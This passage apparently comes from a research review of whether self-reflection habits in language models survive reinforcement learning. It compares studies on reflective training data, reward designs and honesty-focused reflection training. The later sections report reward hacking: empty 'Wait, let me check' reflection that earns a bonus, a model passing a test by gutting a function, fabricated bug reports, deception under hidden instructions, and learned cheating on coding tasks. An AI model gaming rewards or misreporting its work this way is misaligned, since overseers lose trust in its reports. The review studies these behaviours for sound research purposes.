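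The video result is the opposite of what Kang and colleagues found in mathematics, where RL improved first answers but barely changed how much reflection improved on them. *ReflectPO* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as an agent for long tasks, reports a result similar to the one in mathematics. Ordinary RL reduced the number of errors, but the model recovered from the remaining ones about as often as before. Developers therefore can't count on RL to fix a model that is bad at checking its own work.

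### Whether weakness explains the loss

Two experiments test the weakness explanation. Kou and colleagues' seeded Qwen model lost its marker, while Gandhi and colleagues' primed Llama model kept checking and backtracking.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: marker erased | Llama-3.2-3B: habits kept |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RL without the added habit | About 74% on MATH-500 | About 30% on Countdown |
| Mathematics in pretraining | A great deal, for its size | Less specialised |
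| Reflection before the added data | Hardly ever wrote "wait" | Rarely checked or backtracked |
| Ability to detect errors | Unknown | Unknown, but wrong results are easy to spot in Countdown |

The Qwen model lost its marker despite being strong at mathematics, so a model can lose a marker without having low accuracy or lacking mathematical pretraining. Llama was the weaker model on its task and rarely reflected beforehand, yet it kept the habits, so neither low accuracy nor rare reflection is enough to cause the loss. Because the two tasks differ, comparing the accuracy figures gives only a rough idea of how well each model managed without reflection.

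Poor error detection is harder to rule out. Nobody measured how well the seeded Qwen model could tell its right steps from its wrong ones, and a model can be good at mathematics and still be bad at this. Llama, by contrast, only had to compare its result with the target to detect an error. Both outcomes are consistent with the idea that reflection survives when the model can detect its errors on the task. The experiment with tiny transformers, in which frequent false rejections eliminated checking, also supports this idea.

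A model with high accuracy may even be more likely to lose the habit of reflecting. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested prompting a model to reflect on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of the model's candidate answers were wrong and often hurt when at least half were right. On easy questions, it helped only when most but not all of the candidates were wrong. The study involved no RL, but it suggests why a model that already does well might stop reflecting while a weaker one continues.

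Some evidence does fit the weakness explanation. In the Qwen3.5 family, "wait" became rarer during post-training in the two smallest models but not in the two larger ones. Kou and colleagues found that the smallest was also by far the least accurate before post-training, scoring 43.8% on MATH-500, compared with 88% to 90% for the two larger ones. But this evidence comes from only four models in one family. Their developer may also have trained the small models differently, and post-training involves more than RL.

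### Amount, stage, task and recipe

The Qwen and Llama experiments differ in so many other ways that the strength of the base model may have had little to do with their results. The amount of reflective data is one possible explanation, although 1,000 traces were enough for Llama. A fair test would be to fine-tune copies of the Qwen model on increasing numbers of traces that contain real corrections, then run the same RL on each.

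The training stage may matter too. Rahman and colleagues used mathematical documents for continued pretraining and solutions or traces for fine-tuning, so the stage and the type of data changed together. To isolate the effect of the stage, researchers would have to train two copies of a weak base model on the same reflective text, one with the text in a mid-training mix and the other with it as fine-tuning data. Both copies would also need the same amount of ordinary mathematics, since *OctoThinker* shows how much that alone affects RL.

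Researchers could use fewer resources by swapping the tasks, running RL on Countdown with the seeded Qwen model and on competition mathematics with the primed Llama model. If the task determines the outcome, Qwen should keep its reflection and Llama should lose it. If the model's weakness determines it, Llama should be at greater risk on both tasks. The Llama traces would have to be about mathematics as well, since a habit learned only on Countdown might not carry over.

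The recipe is the best-supported of these alternatives, because Kou and colleagues found that different recipes produced different results from the same base model. Running Olmo 3's released recipe on the seeded Qwen model would show whether the loss of the marker was specific to their version of GRPO.

In each of these experiments, researchers should measure the model's error detection before RL begins, using planted errors and continuations of the model's own partial answers with and without reflection. If error detection is a better predictor than initial accuracy of which models keep reflecting, poor error detection is the weakness that matters. If recipes still give different results for models that detect errors equally well, the cause is at least partly RL itself.

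## Designing data and rewards so that a reflective habit lasts

A developer who wants a reflective habit to last through RL can change the text that teaches it, the stage at which the model sees that text, or the reward. If RL strengthens reflection mainly when reflecting makes a right answer more likely, making the reflection more useful should be the most durable approach. Researchers have tried several methods of each kind, but they usually report accuracy after RL, not how often the model still reflected.

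### Examples that prepare a model for RL

Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, asked why the same RL greatly improves some models and barely improves others. They calculated how a single GRPO update on one problem changes a model's performance on other problems. Slightly simplified, the result is

> change in performance ≈ η × √(α(1 − α)) × average of [A′ × (K₊ − K₋)]

Here η is the learning rate and α is the share of right answers in the group. The average is over the model's answers to other problems, each with advantage A′. K₊ and K₋ are each such answer's average "co-influence" with the right and wrong answers in the group, respectively. Two answers have positive co-influence if an update that makes one more probable does the same for the other.

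The term with α is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all or none are. The other term is large when learning from right answers to one problem also makes right answers to other problems more likely. By this account, good preparatory examples leave a model able to solve many problems some of the time and teach it methods that carry over between problems.

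Cen and colleagues tried to achieve both by adding three habits to worked solutions before SFT. They used generated problems in which some quantities depend on others, so a program can tell which quantities the model is able to calculate at any point. The habits were:

- splitting every calculation into single operations;
- gathering the relevant facts before a calculation;
- reflection, which meant starting on a quantity that can't be calculated yet, noticing this and going back.

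The first habit appeared in every step, and each of the others was inserted with 10% probability. The table shows accuracy on new problems from two generated sets, iGSM and PromptBench, that are about as difficult as those used for RL.

| Model and task | Plain solutions, before → after RL | Solutions with added habits, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, iGSM | 40.2% → 46.2% | 44.8% → 91.4% |
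| Llama-3.2-1B, iGSM | 29.6% → 31.0% | 40.4% → 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PromptBench | 13.6% → 37.8% | 2.2% → 55.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PromptBench | 12.6% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 47.6% |

On PromptBench, the added habits made both models worse before RL and much better after it. Accuracy before RL was a poor predictor of accuracy after it, as it was with the traces that Sprague and colleagues built from a model's own attempts.

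Reflection accounted for only part of these gains. When Cen and colleagues added one habit at a time on iGSM, each of the three helped the Qwen model gain more from RL, but no single habit helped Llama much. Reflection made the fine-tuned model's output more varied, while the other two habits made it better at predicting correct solutions. Varied output should help RL because a group of sampled answers is then more likely to include both right and wrong ones.

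Cen and colleagues also tried running RL only on problems of medium difficulty, meaning those the fine-tuned model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. This did not improve on ordinary RL when the model had learned from plain solutions.

The exact frequency of reflection and fact-gathering in the examples made little difference, as long as it was above zero. Cen and colleagues infer that models learn during RL how to use the habits. That is plausible, but they did not report how often the models reflected after RL, so the habit may have grown, shrunk or disappeared. The examples also taught a narrow kind of reflection, in which a model abandons a step it attempted too early. They did not show a model finding and fixing a wrong result.

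The method needs little data or compute. It used 2,000 examples for iGSM and 5,000 for PromptBench, SFT took less than an hour on a server with two A100 GPUs, and RL took two to eight hours. The main difficulty is that someone has to work out which steps depend on which others, and this is much harder for ordinary mathematics than for generated problems.

### Training a model to judge reasoning

Because RL tends to remove checks that are often wrong, another option is to improve the model's judgement first. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained models to compare two reasoning traces for the same problem. The model receives the problem, the correct answer and both traces, then writes a short comparison and decides whether one trace is better, both are good or both are bad.

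Li and colleagues used a much larger Qwen3 model to write the training comparisons. It judged each pair of traces eight times, and they kept the pair only if at least five verdicts agreed. In some pairs, a correct trace from a smaller model was paired with an incorrect one from a larger model, so that the model being trained couldn't rely on superficial signs of a stronger model. They trained first on 70,352 comparisons, then used SFT on 9,484 mathematics traces and RL on 10,659 problems.

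After RL, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 69.4% on mathematics, compared with 67.2% for a model that had the same SFT and RL but no comparisons. The method beat the best alternative by 0.6 points at 8 billion parameters and by 1.1 points at 4 billion. One of the alternatives used SFT on about 80,000 mathematics traces, so more training data alone doesn't explain the gains.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models declined to answer questions that have no answer or leave out necessary information. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about five points higher with the comparisons than without them. The comparisons came before RL and the advantage remained afterwards, which is evidence that a form of trained-in judgement can survive RL.

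It is less clear whether ordinary RL destroys this judgement, as Li and colleagues believed when they developed the method. Ordinary SFT and RL lowered the 14-billion-parameter base model's score from 70.2 to 64.7 when the prompt told it to decline if necessary, but raised it from 54.2 to 60.8 without that instruction. Both comparisons start from the base model, so they can't separate the effect of RL from that of SFT.

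The connection with self-reflection is indirect. During training, the model is given the correct answer, so it can often identify a bad trace from its result, which it can't do when it solves a problem itself. Declining to answer is also different from finding a wrong step and repairing it. The results for mathematics and declining don't show how often the trained models corrected themselves.

Producing the comparisons takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues started with about 91,000 pairs and had a 235-billion-parameter model judge each one eight times, or roughly 728,000 judgements in total.

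### Adding thoughts to ordinary text

A developer can add reasoning to the ordinary documents used in mid-training instead of writing special problems and solutions. *Thinking Mid-training* (Lanchantin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Meta, in which a teacher model inserts "thoughts" between passages of existing text. For example, in a document that gives 408 as the number of pencils in 17 boxes of 24, the teacher might insert the calculation 17 × 20 + 17 × 4.

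The base model first learns to predict both the text and the thoughts. Then, still in mid-training, it goes through RL in which it reads the beginning of a passage, writes its own thought and continues the passage. A judge model compares the continuation with the original and gives a reward of 1 if they match well enough and 0 otherwise. This lets RL favour thoughts that help the model continue the text, whereas imitation rewards any thought that resembles the teacher's. Finally, the model goes through ordinary RL on mathematics problems.

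The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over five benchmarks of mathematics and science, after that final RL stage.

| Mid-training | Tokens in mid-training | Average accuracy after final RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.0% |
| Imitation of text with thoughts | 7.8 billion | 33.5% |
| Imitation of text with thoughts | 10.5 billion | 34.8% |
| Imitation, then RL on thoughts | 8.7 billion | 37.9% |

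The best version reached 38.4%, more than twice the score after mid-training on raw text. The thoughts therefore seem to have helped a great deal, although some of the gain may come from mathematics the model learned from its teacher. RL on thoughts also used tokens more efficiently than further imitation, adding 4.4 points with about 0.9 billion extra tokens, while imitation added 1.3 points with 2.7 billion. These token counts understate the compute that RL needs, because the model has to generate text during RL and the judge has to process it.

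Lanchantin and colleagues reported accuracy, reward and the length of the thoughts, which grew during RL in mid-training, but they did not measure reflection. A long thought may contain no doubts or corrections. Their results show that training on thoughts prepares a weak base model for RL, as the long traces in *OctoThinker* did, but they do not show that a habit of self-correction survived.

Their models would be useful for finding out, because the versions trained on raw text and on text with thoughts go through the same final RL. Researchers could give both versions the planted-error test before and after that stage. If the teacher rarely wrote corrections, researchers would also need a version trained on thoughts that include them.

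### Rewarding reflection that leads to success

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) modified GRPO, which gives every token equal credit, to reward only the reflection. When a model failed a task, they asked it to explain what went wrong and then let it try again. If the second attempt succeeded, they rewarded the tokens of the explanation and set the advantage of all other tokens to zero, including those in the second attempt.

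Failed attempts were collected in advance to save time. During RL, the model wrote several reflections on the same failure, and GRPO compared them by whether the next attempt succeeded. A useless reflection can still precede a successful attempt by luck, but over many samples, helpful reflections should receive higher rewards than useless ones.

The researchers tested the method on Countdown and on function calling, in which a model must choose a software tool and fill in its parameters correctly. They report accuracy after the first attempt and again after the model retried the tasks it had failed. These figures are enough to calculate the share of failures that the model corrected.

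| Model and task | First-attempt accuracy, before → after RL | Accuracy with second attempt, before → after RL | Share of failures corrected, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% → 34.9% | 10.2% → 45.0% | 4% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.7% → 41.6% | 38.0% → 50.3% | 9% → 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 2.2% → 8.8% | 4.6% → 17.8% | 2% → 10% |
| Qwen2-7B, function calling | 66.4% → 72.2% | 69.4% → 77.3% | 9% → 18% |
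| Llama-3.1-8B, function calling | 64.9% → 68.7% | 70.9% → 74.9% | 17% → 20% |

The share of failures that models corrected rose in all ten combinations of model and task that Bensal and colleagues report, though in some only slightly. The remaining failures were probably harder on average, which makes the increase more impressive. By contrast, Kang and colleagues compared models before and after ordinary RL and found that reflection contributed almost no more after it than before.

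However, the conditions were favourable. An external checker identified the failed answers, so the model never had to detect an error and could not change a right answer to a wrong one. A second attempt without reflection would also have corrected some of the errors.

First attempts also improved, although training didn't reward any of their tokens. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to write better reflections improves reasoning in general. Alternatively, some reflections may have contained much of the solution, so rewarding them would have taught the model to solve the task. Reflections became shorter and more general after training, which is some evidence against this second explanation.

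The method requires a reliable checker, a second attempt for each sampled reflection, and a model that can already reflect to some extent. Bensal and colleagues used four to eight H100 GPUs per model. They left out results for the smallest models they tried, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, because these had very limited ability to answer or reflect.

The experiment did not start with models trained to reflect, so it does not show whether this reward preserves an existing habit. It also does not show whether the models reflected more often without a prompt. To find out, researchers could fine-tune a model on reflective traces and then compare training with this reward to ordinary GRPO.

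### The risk of paying for reflection itself

Giving the model a bonus whenever it reflects would be simpler, but it can reinforce reflection that lowers accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and any answer with reflection earns an extra 0.2. In the earlier example, the model is right 40% of the time when it reflects and 50% when it doesn't. Its average reward is then 0.6 with reflection and 0.5 without, so RL makes reflection more common.

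The model can do better still by writing "Wait, let me check" and then continuing without checking. This keeps its accuracy at 50% and earns the bonus, for an average reward of 0.7. Empty reflection is therefore the best strategy for a model that checks badly. If its checks raised accuracy above 50%, real checking would earn more, but such a model might have kept the habit without a bonus.

*REA-RL* uses a more careful version of this idea to stop a reward for short answers from removing reflection. It counts "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but" per token, and treats several of these words close together as one. The reflection reward is

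> min(0, D / D₀.₂ − 1)

Here D is the density of reflective words in an answer, and D₀.₂ is the density below which the lowest fifth of the training data falls. If D₀.₂ were one reflective word per 200 tokens, an answer with one per 400 would lose 0.5, and an answer with one per 100 would get the same reward as one at the threshold. The model therefore gains nothing by adding more reflective words after it reaches the threshold, for example by writing "Wait, wait, wait".

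The researchers applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens per reflective word, which is higher when the model reflects less often.

| Reward | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens per reflective word | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens per reflective word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 91.7% | 105 | 48.3% | 85 |
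| Correct answers only | 92.9% | 98 | 50.4% | 82 |
| Correct and short answers | 86.0% | 814 | 50.0% | 99 |
| Correct and short answers, with a minimum for reflection | 92.7% | 142 | 54.6% | 86 |

When only correct answers were rewarded, the model used reflective words about as often as before, so their use again survived ordinary RL. Rewarding short answers cut their use almost eightfold on the easy GSM8K problems. With the minimum, most of the reflective words remained and accuracy recovered.

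The last version also stopped rewarding wrong answers for being short. On GSM8K, its answers were about twice as long as those of the version without the minimum. The extra working, rather than the reflection, may explain much of the recovery in accuracy.

This design limits padding, but *REA-RL* doesn't measure how many of the preserved reflections corrected anything. No published experiment seems to have given a bonus for reflection and then measured how much of the added reflection was empty. The best evidence of this risk comes from RL without a bonus, during which the Olmo 3 model that Kou and colleagues studied increasingly wrote "wait" before restating something already right. Researchers could measure the effect of a bonus by training one model with it and one without, then comparing how often each model's reflections correct a wrong answer and how often they replace a right one with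 an error.

### Reflection on conduct

Developers may also want a model to consider whether its actions are honest or harmful. This kind of reflection is harder to reward in RL, because a checker that compares final answers or runs tests can verify a calculation but usually can't detect whether the model behaved honestly while producing it.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added such reflections from the start of pretraining. They had a language model write short first-person comments on documents in light of a written set of values, which they call a constitution. They annotated every document that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal volume of harmless ones, together about 10% of the total. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

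Models with 3 billion parameters were trained on 500 billion tokens. One version saw the comments throughout pretraining, and another saw them only in mid-training at the end. Both learned from the same comments, and the loss covered the same tokens, so this is an unusually clean test of how the training stage matters. Research on mathematical reflection still lacks a comparison of this kind.

The early version followed the constitution better and chose safer actions in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training data. The late version hardly improved on either. For resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model), adding the comments late worked at least as well as adding them early. The early version's advantage on the dilemmas was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 in a smaller pair of models trained on 100 billion tokens. With only two sizes, it's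 hard to say whether the advantage would keep growing.

Minder and colleagues tested the effect against later SFT, not RL, so whether it survives RL is unknown. The SFT data mostly reinforced the effect, because the example answers also expressed the desired values through first-person reflection. The benefits shrank when the fine-tuning data did not match in this way, so RL with an unrelated reward might weaken the effect too. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the comments have to be in the data before pretraining begins. In this case, a model annotated 51.4 million documents.

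Anthropic's method, counterfactual reflection training, starts from a finished model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers applied it to Claude Haiku 4.5. They took partial records of the model working on ten thousand tasks and interrupted each with a question, such as whether there were principles it should be thinking about. The same model wrote the target answers with principles from Anthropic's constitution in its prompt. The researchers then removed those principles and fine-tuned the model on the answers alone. They did not train it on better actions in the tasks.

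The model behaved more honestly in the tests, even though nobody asked it to reflect and it did not write out any reflections. In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one, and the model had to report on its progress. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real), the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, the model had hidden instructions to deceive a user, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

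The researchers also found that internal patterns associated with words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active after training. Suppressing these patterns raised the trained model's score on the fabrication test from 0.07 to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25, so nearly all of the improvement from training depended on them. On the deception test, suppression raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement on that test must have another source.

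These results are good evidence that training a model to express a principle can change its unprompted behavior. But the researchers measured the effect straight after fine-tuning and describe no later RL, so it is unknown whether the effect would survive RL.

RL could well work against reflection that leads a model to admit failure. In one of the training examples, the model made a failing test pass by replacing a function with one that did nothing useful. If the reward depends only on passing tests, that trick gets a reward of 1 and an honest admission of failure gets 0. Reflection that leads to the admission would then lower the reward, even though the reflection is accurate. Reflection on a calculation doesn't have this problem, because finding a real error usually improves the final answer.

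In a separate experiment in the same paper, a tendency that began with synthetic text grew stronger when the reward agreed with it and survived a later round of RL that pushed against it. The model first learned about cheating on coding tasks from synthetic documents, then learned to cheat during RL on coding, and finally went through RL for safety. Internal patterns associated with words such as "trick" and "fraud" appeared after the documents, became stronger during RL on coding and weakened somewhat during RL for safety. This is only one model, tested on 40 prompts, and the tendency is not reflection.

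### Testing a habit against a neutral one

Before relying on any of these methods, a developer can test it on a small scale by extending Kou and colleagues' comparison of "Wait," with "Next,". The developer trains three copies of the same model on the same solutions, adding reflections for the first copy, a neutral habit in the same places for the second, and nothing for the third. The neutral habit, such as restating the units of a quantity, should take up about as many tokens as the reflections, or a length limit will put only the reflective model at a disadvantage.

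All three copies then go through the same RL, with several random seeds each. The developer measures both habits before RL, at regular intervals during it and at the end. Measuring only before and after could miss a rate that rises and then falls, as it did in Olmo 3. The timing of a decline can also help show whether the habit was useless from the start or became useless as first answers improved.

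| Neutral habit after RL | Reflective habit after RL | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | Gone | RL removed the style of the added text, or both habits lowered the reward |
| Gone | Kept | Reflection helped the model earn reward |
| Kept | Gone | Reflection lowered the reward |
| Kept | Kept | RL put little pressure on either habit |

If a reflective habit survives reinforcement learning, it still has to pass the planted-error test. If it disappears, researchers need to compare partial answers continued with and without reflection. Showing that a habit has disappeared takes many samples. Even if 1,000 sampled answers contain no reflection, up to about 0.3% of the model's answers could still contain some, at the 95% confidence level.

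Such a test doesn't have to take much compute. RL on Cen and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on two GPUs, so training three copies with three seeds each would take about three days on the same hardware. A larger model may behave differently, so a developer should repeat at least the comparison between the reflective and neutral habits at the intended size.

The same design works for reflection on conduct. The neutral comments could describe a document's subject or style instead of its values. The RL tasks should include some where cheating earns a higher reward, because otherwise RL puts no pressure on the model to become less honest.
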